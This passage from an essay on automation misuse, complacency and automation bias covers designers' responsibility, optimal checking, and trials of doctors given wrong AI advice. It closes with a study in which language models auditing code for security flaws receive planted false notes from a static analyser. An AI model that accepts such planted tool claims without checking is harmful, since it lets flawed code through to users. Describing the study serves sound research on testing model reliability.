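A defender of the strong claim can reply that designers need to predict only the average. Here is an invented example. Twenty readers each receive 50 wrong recommendations a year, 1,000 in all. With one version of an aid they follow between 20 and 95 per cent of these, depending on the reader, and the average is 60 per cent. With another version the range is 5 to 70 per cent and the average is 30. If *W* is the total number of wrong recommendations and *a* is the average share that readers follow, the number they follow is

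*Wa*,

which is 600 with one version and 300 with the other.

The most careful reader with the worse version follows fewer wrong recommendations than the least careful reader with the better one. But patients suffer about 600 errors with the worse version and about 300 with the better one, and a designer can predict that difference without knowing anything about a particular reader. Design can therefore have a large effect even when readers differ widely, and a designer who has measured both averages can't excuse the worse version by saying that people vary.

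This reply defends the weak claim well but not the strong one, because the better version still leaves 300 errors. A designer has shown due regard for human performance if they tested several versions with ordinary readers, chose the best, warned hospitals about the remaining problem and knew of no affordable way to reduce it further. If some of the 300 errors then come from readers who had the time and knowledge to check, those errors are misuse without abuse. If foreseeing them were enough to make the designer responsible, every aid that people sometimes overrely on would count as abuse, however carefully it was designed, and the word "due" in the definition would have no meaning.

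The strong claim also fails at the other extreme, where abuse is worst. If the readers at the second clinic can't do better than the aid in the time they have, they rely on it appropriately, and the manager's quota causes the errors without any misuse. An investigator might still write "overreliance" in the report, which is the misplaced blame that Elish describes. Correcting that mistake would reclassify some cases from misuse to abuse, but it would not show that all the others are abuse too.

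Designing for the average can also cause problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the discipline for treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. A hospital that forced every reader into the same routine might stop Peter from accepting everything, but it might also stop Anna from giving extra time to surgical patients, which no procedure requires.

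### What would count as evidence of abuse

Whether a designer or manager has committed abuse depends on a standard of care. An observer can see Peter accept a false mark but can't see someone act "without due regard", because the phrase describes what that person failed to consider. To show abuse, one has to establish how much regard was due and how much the designer or manager gave. The regard due depends on how much harm the automation could do and how easily the person could have learned about its effects on operators. Records, if they exist, can establish how much regard the person gave.

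Errors made after a hospital starts using the aid don't settle either point, because a careful designer can be unlucky and a careless one may sell to hospitals whose readers happen to be good at catching mistakes. What people did before the aid was introduced is better evidence.

Skipping user testing is one example. A designer who has never watched ordinary operators use the aid, including when it is wrong, has little basis for predicting what they will do. A new alarm threshold needs more testing than a new colour scheme. Testing can also be inadequate if the only testers are the engineers who built the aid and know its weak points, because their results are a poor guide to how a tired reader will use it on a night shift.

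Ignored warnings are stronger evidence, because they show that the manager knew of the problem. Operators may have complained that they couldn't keep up, or another site may have reported that its staff had stopped checking. A dated letter on file makes it hard for the manager to claim ignorance. But it doesn't prove that the manager gave the warning too little weight, because staff also complain about changes that turn out well.

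Staffing cuts need a comparison with the work that remains. If an aid really does remove half the work, a smaller staff may have as much time per case as before. A simple ratio helps here. Let *n* be the number of outputs that need a proper check, *t* the time each check takes and *T* the staff time available. The share that staff can check is at most

*T* / (*nt*).

At the second clinic, *T* is 333 minutes for 1,000 images and a close reading takes two minutes, so the readers can check only about 17 per cent of the images, which is not quite enough to cover even the marked ones. This calculation shows that the task is impossible as set, and anyone could have done it before the aid arrived, without studying the readers. Proving abuse also requires showing that the manager should have done the calculation, and that is easy to show in this case.

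Written standards can make it clearer what counts as due regard. The FAA's *Automation* sets minimum human-factors requirements for automated systems, and an auditor can check a product against them. Green proposes a more demanding rule for governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. An outsider could then at least check whether the agency had such evidence and how good it was. Neither approach makes abuse simple to measure, because a company can meet each requirement on paper and still build an aid that its operators find unworkable.

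Counting cases of abuse across an industry would be harder than identifying one. Bainbridge wrote that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were difficult to interpret. Some kinds of error are more likely to be reported than others, and people disagree about where an error began. It is also unclear what counts as one case. A badly chosen alarm threshold in 500 hospitals could be one act of abuse by the manufacturer or, if each hospital should have tested it, 501 acts, counting one for each hospital as well.

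The effects of particular decisions are easier to study. A hospital group planning a quota could introduce it first at randomly chosen clinics and compare how often readers there and at its other clinics accepted false marks. This would measure how much the quota increased reliance on wrong advice, even if people disagreed about whether the quota was abuse.

### What later authors took from the 1997 article

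Several later works cite Parasuraman and Riley on misuse and disuse but leave out abuse. The abstract of the 2001 Army report by Dzindolet and colleagues cites their article when describing operators who underuse automated aids or rely on them too much. In 2004, Lee and See cited it when they described "flawed partnerships" between people and automation as misuse and disuse. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce named the same two failures in the title of their 2002 paper.

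Elish doesn't use abuse as a category when she cites the 1997 article, which is more surprising because her subject is so close to abuse. She cites it, together with Bainbridge's article, for the point that automation doesn't simply free people to think about more important decisions.

Recent research on AI advice also focuses on the person who receives it. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 2026 review, all of which score what people did with an AI's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors caused by unreasonable workloads as automation bias. Those errors need another name, and "abuse" would suit many of them.

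These examples show a pattern in some well-known work, but they are too few to show how common it is. Estimating that would require a random sample of the works that cite the 1997 article. There are also exceptions, such as John Lee's 2008 review of the article, which discussed designers and managers at length. Authors can also study the subject without using the word, as Green does when he asks whether officials have given overseers a task they can perform.

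None of these papers explains the omission, so any reason for it is an inference. The most likely reason is that operators are much easier to study. A psychologist can bring 90 students into a laboratory, show each of them 200 photographs and count their errors within weeks. To study abuse, the psychologist would need dozens of companies willing to open their design records, and would have to wait years for the results. Misuse and disuse, unlike abuse, both describe how much someone relies on an aid, so a single experiment can measure both. The word "abuse" may also put researchers off, particularly those who depend on manufacturers for access to equipment and staff.

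Laboratory experiments may also hide abuse from the researchers who run them. In an experiment on misuse, the experimenter takes the place of the designer and manager, deciding how often the aid fails, how it presents its advice and how much other work participants have. If every participant works under the same conditions, the only differences left to explain are those between participants.

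## Whether overreliance can be identified without hindsight

To call an operator overreliant, an observer needs evidence that the operator was checking the aid too little before it failed, when nobody knew the failure was coming. The failure itself is not enough evidence, because anyone can see afterward that the operator should have checked.

Suppose the aid at the invented hospital makes no errors for a week, and Peter still accepts its advice without looking at the images. Someone watching him could record this, and it would be evidence of how he checks even though no error occurred. An investigator who knows only that Peter sent a sick patient home in May has much less evidence, because the record doesn't show whether he looked at the image.

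### Complacency as a new name for the outcome

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one.

A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things we can measure. If a crew fails to notice that the autopilot has disengaged and we call them complacent, we still don't know whether they looked away, misread the display or had too much else to do.

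Folk models are also unfalsifiable. If an operator counts as complacent for missing a failure and vigilant for catching one, complacency will fit every accident, because the only evidence for it is the miss it is supposed to explain.

The last criticism is that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. For example, an experimenter finds that people watching gauges in a laboratory overlook some faults, and an investigator then uses the experimenter's term for this to describe an experienced crew struggling with a broken light.

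*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) repeats researcher John Flach's example of circular reasoning about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. An investigator concludes that a pilot lost situation awareness because he was complacent, but infers the complacency from the loss of situation awareness. Dekker adds that this "loss" is only the difference between what the pilot knew then and what the investigator knows now. The investigator knows how the flight ended, so there will always be a difference.

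Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied to this criticism and to a similar 2002 paper by Dekker and David Woods. They argued that researchers can measure all three concepts in their title through people's behaviour, physical responses and self-reports, supplemented by computer models. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could count against them.

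Complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, was not one of the three concepts, so the reply doesn't settle whether complacency can be measured. It does suggest a test. If complacency is distinct from performance, a researcher should be able to measure it without knowing whether the operator caught the failure.

De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, proposed a compromise: treating such concepts as mainly operational. A researcher would define a concept by the procedure for measuring it, without claiming that it corresponds to anything in the operator's mind. "Complacency" in an experiment would then mean a low score on a stated measure of checking.

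Dekker rejected the compromise as an "ethical cop-out", because people outside the laboratory treat these concepts as real faults in real people. He objects to how others use the word, which doesn't show that the measurements are unsound. A score can be good evidence in an experiment, but problems arise when someone applies the word to an operator whose checking nobody measured.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on how people perform. The best-known experiment on complacency had already measured performance, although its title used the word "complacency".

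### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants completed four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they simultaneously kept a moving target centred by hand, managed the aircraft's fuel, and supervised an automated system that monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The automation dealt with most malfunctions, and participants had to catch those it missed.

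For some participants, the automation's reliability, here the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. The high level was 87.5 per cent. Some later accounts put the low level at 52 per cent and others at 56.25 per cent. The second figure seems more likely because it is exactly 9 malfunctions out of 16, just as 87.5 per cent is 14 out of 16.

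Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes of automation. In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

Unlike accident investigators, the experimenters could count catches as well as misses. They also had a comparison group, so their results could have contradicted the claim that constant reliability makes people miss more.

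Average reliability doesn't explain the difference, because the automation missed about 28 per cent of malfunctions on average in both the constant and the varying conditions, assuming equal numbers of people were assigned to constant high and constant low reliability. The conditions differed in whether reliability changed while people were using the automation. The changes may have kept reminding people that it could fail, or people with constant automation may have settled into a routine that didn't include checking the gauges.

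The high detection rate with the gauges alone shows that people could read them and recognise a failure. The combination of constant automation and other work led to the many misses, since people with varying automation did well despite having the same two other tasks. But a detection rate can't show what participants were doing when they missed a failure. A person who never looked at the gauges would get the same score as one who looked straight at them without taking them in.

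Dzindolet and colleagues cite the 1993 result as an example of misuse. Their definition of misuse requires that relying less on the automation would have given a better result, and a low detection rate alone doesn't show that. Catching more failures might have meant tracking the target less accurately or letting a fuel tank run low. The 82 per cent detection rate shows that people could catch many more failures while doing the other tasks. Whether the improvement was worthwhile depends on any loss of performance on those tasks and how much they mattered.

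### Looking and noticing

In the 1993 experiment the automation failed often, missing one malfunction in eight even at its best. Real automation may work for months between failures. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore tested people with automation that failed only once in a session. Most people noticed the malfunction if they were monitoring by hand or had nothing else to do. Only about half noticed it when the automation was in charge of monitoring and they had the other flight tasks to do. People were also less likely to notice a failure late in the session than an early one.

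As in the student experiment with the joystick, the comparison with people working by hand shows that automation can make people worse at noticing the same event. People noticed the failure less often later in a session, which suggests that their monitoring got worse, although the decline might reflect fatigue as much as growing confidence in the machine. Each session had only one failure, so whether a person noticed it is weak evidence of how closely they were watching, since a careful person may have looked away at the wrong moment.

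Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned of conflicts (aircraft on course to pass too close to each other) and recorded where the controllers looked. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had also made fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot long enough to take something in) on the radar display.

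Eye movements come closer than detection rates to avoiding the circularity that Flach described. A researcher can count fixations before the aid fails and use them to predict who will miss the failure. The finding that a controller has stopped looking at the radar then doesn't depend on the controller having already missed something.

The fixations still don't show whether looking less was a mistake. The aid was meant to relieve controllers of some of the searching, so it would be odd if they looked at the radar as much as before. A controller might have used the time to plan the next few minutes of traffic. The correlation could also arise if controllers who were struggling with their workload both looked less and missed more.

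People can look at a display without noticing what is on it. In 1997 Duley and colleagues superimposed the automated engine display on the manual tracking task, so that participants following the target already had the gauges in view. Participants still missed failures of the automation, so looking elsewhere can't be the only reason people miss them.

Duley and colleagues' result suggests that an aid may need to do more than put important information where operators are already looking, which is the remedy a designer might draw from the air traffic study. The result also makes it harder to judge the operator. Someone who turns away from a display could at least have acted differently. It is harder to say what a person should have done differently if they had the gauges in front of them and failed to take them in, since people don't choose what they fail to notice.

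These results partly answer the charge that nobody could ever disprove complacency. If complacency means failing to look, it implies a prediction about the superimposed display that turned out to be wrong. Defenders can keep the concept by redefining it as a failure of attention that can occur even when someone is looking in the right place. This is reasonable if the new definition also leads to predictions that could fail. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint stands if researchers change the definition whenever a result contradicts it.

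### An optimal rate of checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that a missed failure doesn't show that an operator was complacent, and neither does a low rate of checking by itself. An operator can look at only one instrument at a time, so checking one takes time away from the others. The optimal rate for checking each instrument depends on how often it is likely to show a problem and how serious it would be to miss that problem. Moray and Inagaki held that we can infer complacency only when an operator checks less often than the optimal rate.

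An operator who checks at the optimal rate can still miss most failures. Suppose the best schedule for a busy operator is to look at a gauge every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for two minutes before disappearing. If faults start at random times, the operator will see only one in five.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency" because it assigns blame. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". In the example, a designer could keep each fault on the screen until somebody acknowledges it, and the operator would catch every fault without looking more often.

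Their standard applies to errors in both directions. An operator may check too seldom, about as often as they should, or too often, which Moray later called scepticism. A pilot who rereads a reliable gauge every few seconds may detect all its failures, and so appear to monitor very well, while missing something more important elsewhere.

### When skipping the check is rational

A hypothetical example shows how a sensible operator can miss a failure. A machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and an uncaught failure causes a loss of 500 units. A check takes time and attention worth 1 unit and always reveals the failure early enough to prevent the loss.

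Without a check, the expected loss in an hour is

0.001 × 500 = 0.5.

Each hourly check therefore uses one unit to prevent an average loss of half a unit, so the operator saves an average of half a unit per hour by skipping it. Over 1,000 hours, checking every hour would use 1,000 units, while never checking would lose an average of 500.

Suppose the machine fails at three o'clock. A check that hour would have cost 1 unit and saved 500, and an investigator may well write that the operator should have made it. But the operator had no way to tell that hour from the others. The only policy sure to catch the failure was to check every hour, which costs twice as much as not checking, so skipping the check was the right decision even in the hour the machine failed.

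An operator who makes the best choice every hour will also probably have a failure to explain before long. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* hours is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Over a working year of 1,700 hours, such an operator has about an 82 per cent chance of missing at least one failure, so a company with 100 of these operators could expect about 82 to do so. If it treated every miss as evidence of complacency, it would discipline most of them for following the policy that costs the company least.

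The conclusion changes if the operator can recognise the risky hours. Suppose that one hour in 100 follows a software update and carries a 1 in 50 chance of failure, while the overall rate remains 1 in 1,000. A check after an update prevents 10 units of loss on average and costs 1, so the operator should make it. In every other hour the chance of failure is about 1 in 1,240, and checking is still not worthwhile. Over 1,000 hours the policies compare like this:

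| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss from failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every hour | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never check | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Check only after updates | 10 | 400 | 410 |

An operator who knows about a machine's updates but never checks it is relying on it too much. A supervisor can establish this from the records of updates and checks, even if the machine has never failed. Another operator who checks after every update may miss a failure that occurs between updates without having done anything wrong. Comparing the two by how many failures they missed could easily make the second operator look more overreliant than the first.

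Overreliance can be identified without hindsight if someone knows the costs and the chance of failure. The chance of failure is often harder to determine. Checking the machine becomes worthwhile when it fails more than once in 500 hours. An operator who has worked 1,000 hours without a failure might think the machine is much safer than that, but a machine that fails once in 500 hours has about a 14 per cent chance of running that long without one. That chance falls to 5 per cent only after about 1,500 hours. With a new aid, or an old one after a major update, nobody may have enough experience to know the optimal rate of checking.

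The costs can be just as uncertain. A minute of a controller's attention has no market price, and its value changes with the traffic.

### Applying the standard to the experiments

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to work out an optimal sampling rate for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, so that they could compare what people did with the strategy that had the lowest penalty. They then applied the model to data from earlier research.

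People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, which supports the suspicion that they were dividing their attention badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with the conclusion that complacency had caused the poor performance. We would expect people's monitoring to get worse if they were growing complacent as the automation proved reliable, and to improve if they were still learning to juggle several tasks.

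The model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In the example of the hourly check, the best strategy depends on reliability. If the machine failed once in 400 hours instead of once in 1,000, a check would prevent 1.25 units of loss and be worth making. The two models penalize different things, so neither result refutes the other. But an operator can be complacent according to one model and not according to another, so a researcher who uses the word has to state and defend the model behind it.

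The stakes also differ greatly between the experiments. A participant who missed a gauge in the 1993 simulation lost nothing outside the laboratory, and may have found the moving target more interesting. A conflict missed by a working controller could cause two airliners to collide. A low rate of checking is therefore much harder to defend in a real control room, unless the controller was using the time to prevent other collisions.

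The experiments show that people with other work to do can be worse at detecting a problem when automation does the monitoring than when they monitor by hand. That matters to designers whether or not anyone is to blame. The experiments don't show that the participants chose badly, because that depends on what they would have given up by checking more. To find out, an experimenter could tell participants how reliable the automation is and how much pay they will lose for each missed failure and each lapse in their other tasks. Anyone who then checked less than would minimize their expected losses would be relying on the automation too much, even if they happened to catch every failure.

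## Whether misuse comes from biased judgment or divided attention

A reader who misses the X-ray aid's mistake may have been busy with something else, or may have weighed the evidence and decided that the aid was probably right. In their account of automation bias, Mosier and Skitka attribute such errors mainly to judgment. In the 1993 engine-monitoring study, participants missed many failures only when they also had other tasks, which suggests that divided attention was the cause. Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays the central part in both.

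### The 2010 model

Parasuraman and Manzey's model starts with complacency potential, an operator's tendency to become less attentive to a particular automated system. Reliable and consistent performance by the system increases this tendency, as do some characteristics of the operator, such as a favourable attitude to technology.

This tendency does little harm until other tasks compete for attention. An operator with nothing else to do will probably look at the gauges anyway. One who also has to steer must take attention away from something, and the work a reliable machine is handling seems the safest choice. The operator then looks at fewer sources of information, or looks at them without taking much in, and gradually loses track of what the system is doing.

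In this model, omission and commission errors have the same origin, and neither occurs if the aid is right. The error is one of omission if the aid fails to report a problem, and one of commission if it gives wrong advice.

Each time the operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems more reasonable. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. A failure that the operator notices has the opposite effect.

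At the invented hospital, about one unmarked image in 82 shows disease. A new reader who carefully checks 50 unmarked images has a 54 per cent chance of finding nothing that the aid missed, and may conclude that the checks are a waste of time. If she stops checking, she won't find the errors that might change her mind. Unless somebody tells her how the patients fared, she can't tell a missed cancer from a correct result.

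Parasuraman and Manzey offered the model as a guide for research and design. It has no equations and doesn't quantify the influences it includes, so it can't predict how many failures a given operator will miss. It does predict the direction of some effects. For example, removing competing tasks should reduce errors, and so should letting operators see the aid fail.

### Looking at the evidence and still following the aid

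Suppose a pilot gets a fire warning, looks at the engine's temperature gauge, which shows a normal reading, and shuts the engine down anyway. If the cause is biased judgment, the pilot took in the reading but gave it too little weight. If the cause is divided attention, the pilot looked at the gauge without taking in the reading, perhaps because the pilot was already thinking about where to land.

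The two accounts predict different results if a researcher tests such pilots further:

| Test | If the pilot discounted the reading | If the reading did not register |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the gauge showed | The pilot can say | The pilot guesses |
| Take away the pilot's other tasks | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Tell the pilot how often warnings are false | Fewer errors | Little change |

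The question about the gauge should ask for something that could not be inferred from the warning, such as the exact reading, because pilots in the 1998 engine-fire trial "remembered" signs of fire that had never appeared.

Misuse seems to come from both biased judgment and divided attention. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people supervise a simulated process with an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Their results suggested three ways people came to follow the wrong diagnosis (a commission error). Some didn't check all the information they needed, some checked it but discounted what contradicted the aid, and others looked at the contradictory information without properly processing it.

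Skipping the checks fits either account, since a person may be busy with other work or may have already decided to trust the aid. Looking without processing fits the attention account, as does the earlier finding that people missed failures on gauges superimposed on the task they were watching. Discounting is a problem for the attention account. Maria, the reader, gave a shadow her full attention and then deferred to the aid because of a sales brochure.

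The 2010 model is more useful if "attention" covers only what a person looks at and takes in. It then explains most omission errors and many commission errors, and the rest need a theory of judgment. A defender of the model could extend "attention" to include the weight people give to facts they have understood and can repeat, so that discounting evidence counts as withdrawing attention from it. No commission error could then count against the model. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to "complacency" for the same reason.

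### Training, accountability and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Two years earlier, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had published an experiment on training, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008).

Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process control system, with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experimenters exposed one group to wrong diagnoses during training and told the other group only that the aid could be wrong. Later the aid gave everyone a false recommendation. To measure complacency, the experimenters recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it, so they could identify insufficient checking even when the aid was right.

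People generally checked too little, and those who followed the aid's false recommendation had checked especially little. But some people who checked too little did not follow it, so complacency could lead to the error but did not always do so. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked significantly more than those who had only heard that it could, though their checking was still incomplete.

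The experiment was better suited to measuring checking than errors, because each participant checks many times in a session but can follow the critical false recommendation only once. Suppose seven of the 24 participants had followed it, five without the special training and two with it. Even if the training had no effect, a split at least that uneven between two groups of 12 would occur by chance in more than a third of such experiments. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a worthwhile reduction in commission errors.

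Telling people about the bias can also help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), which reports the comparison of pairs and individuals described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues explicitly taught some students about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One possible reason is that an instruction from the aid reminds trained people to check it, whereas nothing on the screen reminds them when the aid is silent, so they may be looking elsewhere even if they remember the warning.

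These results are consistent with the 2010 conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, but not if it means reduce. A manager who read only the conclusion might cancel a course that would have done some good. Manzey probably didn't mean "reduce", since the paper on his own experiment recommended exposure to failures to lower the risk. Neither study shows how long the benefit lasts. If the model's feedback loop is right, months of correct advice after the course would erode the benefit, and operators would need to see failures regularly.

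Whether accountability reduces errors depends partly on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own, which may be why imposed accountability had no significant effect on them in a 1998 study.

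Both accounts can explain the students' improvement. People who expect to justify a decision may weigh the evidence more carefully, or they may look at the instruments more often. The attention account also implies that accountability could backfire if, for example, a hospital held its image readers accountable for the number of images they read per hour, which would direct their attention to speed.

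Adding a second person did not help students, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) that professional two-person crews did no better than pilots who had flown alone. If two people each independently missed 40 per cent of an aid's silent failures, the pair would miss only 16 per cent. For the pair to miss 40 per cent, each would have to independently miss about 63 per cent, or the two would have to miss mostly the same failures. Each may leave the checking to the other, or both may be watching the same part of the screen. Having one person only check the aid might work better than asking both to be careful, but these comparisons did not test that.

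### Doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Evidence from medicine has since supported the 2010 claim about experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

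| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, though the very experienced radiologists still got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. More experienced pilots had made more omission errors, but a radiologist's experience is largely practice at the judgment the aid is meant to support.

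Randomised trials with language models began to add evidence in 2025. A language model can word a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a trial in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?* before the trial began, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group was which.

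The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the flawed group. The effect might have been larger if all the participants had consulted ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent in each group did.

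The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice does. How much the doctors overrelied is harder to tell, because no group worked without the AI. If doctors in the flawed group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they must have made the right first choice in about 62 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The bad advice did a lot of harm on those cases if unaided doctors would have got 85 per cent right, but no net harm if they would have got 60 per cent right, in which case the other group's lead came from the help it received.

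An experiment with a baseline suggests that wrong advice can do real harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. Correct ones raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, according to the review, though this presumably refers to odds, since a probability above one in ten cannot grow tenfold. An aid this beneficial could leave doctors better off overall even if they followed some of its bad advice.

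The doctors in Pakistan had about twelve minutes per case and no second task, so competing tasks can't explain why they accepted errors. This counts against the simplest form of the attention account. The doctors may still have saved effort by checking less, lacked the knowledge to recognise the error, or noticed the contrary signs in the case but trusted ChatGPT more. To distinguish these possibilities, which the scores do not, researchers would need to record what each doctor looked up and ask afterwards about the findings that contradicted the advice.

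The 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune, which agrees with the 2010 review. Because every participant had the training, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the damage, which would require a comparison with untrained doctors given the same errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports on a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise. The paper describes empirical research on automation bias at that stage of training as still limited.

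Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, looked for signs that doctors were copying its content into their clinical notes. An attempt to classify notes by whether the doctor had received the chatbot's help did little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against misuse, because notes can look alike on average even if a few doctors followed bad advice in a few cases, and the trial did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

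*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence also comes from written cases. A doctor in a consultation has to listen, ask questions and read suggestions at the same time. If misuse comes from divided attention, doctors should accept suggestions uncritically more often in consultations than when working from a written case.

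### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

The evidence so far is mixed on whether explaining an AI's advice reduces automation bias. An explanation should help if doctors follow wrong advice because they can't see how the AI reached it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that a language model's account of why a diagnosis is likely can help a doctor understand and verify it. But *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally raise people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

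An explanation can make checking easier, for instance by naming the finding on the scan that supports the diagnosis so the doctor can look for it. It can also replace checking, because three paragraphs of fluent reasoning give a tired doctor a sense of having examined the case. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models signal expertise through citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing, and state invented facts in the same tone as true ones. This may make automation bias worse than it was with older aids. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

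Another option is to warn users about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The doctors in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

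The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. A red light should help if attention is short, because it shows doctors where to look, and also if judgment is biased, because it is evidence that the advice is wrong. The benchmark figure can affect only judgment, because it is the same for every case and can't direct doctors to the cases where the advice is wrong. Since the treatment group got both signals, the trial can't show which one worked. A follow-up could test them separately by giving some doctors only the light and others only the figure.

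The light is a second decision aid, and doctors can misuse it too. It had an advantage in this trial because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and three other models had no reason to make the same ones. Models trained on similar material may make the same errors on their own, in which case the light would be green for wrong advice instead of warning the doctor.

Doctors can also form an opinion before they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes an experiment in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The effect was particularly strong among doctors who saw a language model's explanation first, which the researchers had not expected of experienced clinicians. Dzindolet and colleagues had suspected that order mattered,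 but they could compare only different tasks.

Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's advice examine the case before that advice gives them a reason to stop, as the attention account would recommend. But deciding first may also make them attached to their own answers, so that they reject some good advice as well as some bad. The students who chose to be paid for their own answers rather than a more accurate aid's had all answered first. Deferring less to the AI is an improvement only if it prevents more errors than it adds, so a fair test has to include cases where the AI is right and the doctor's first opinion is wrong.

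### When the operator is a language model

Software developers now give language models tools to use, which puts the model in the operator's position. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when the tool is wrong. The models decided whether a short piece of code contained a security flaw. The aid was a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and its notes listed which safety checks were present or missing.

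Liu and Gao used pairs of real functions, one with a flaw and one with that flaw repaired, and varied only the notes given to the model. Some notes were true. False assurances described a missing check as present, for example by citing line 12 as the place where the program tests a value when line 12 contains no such test. False alarms described an existing check as missing. The model could refute either kind of false note by reading the code. The study used 916 pairs, 11 configurations of models from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

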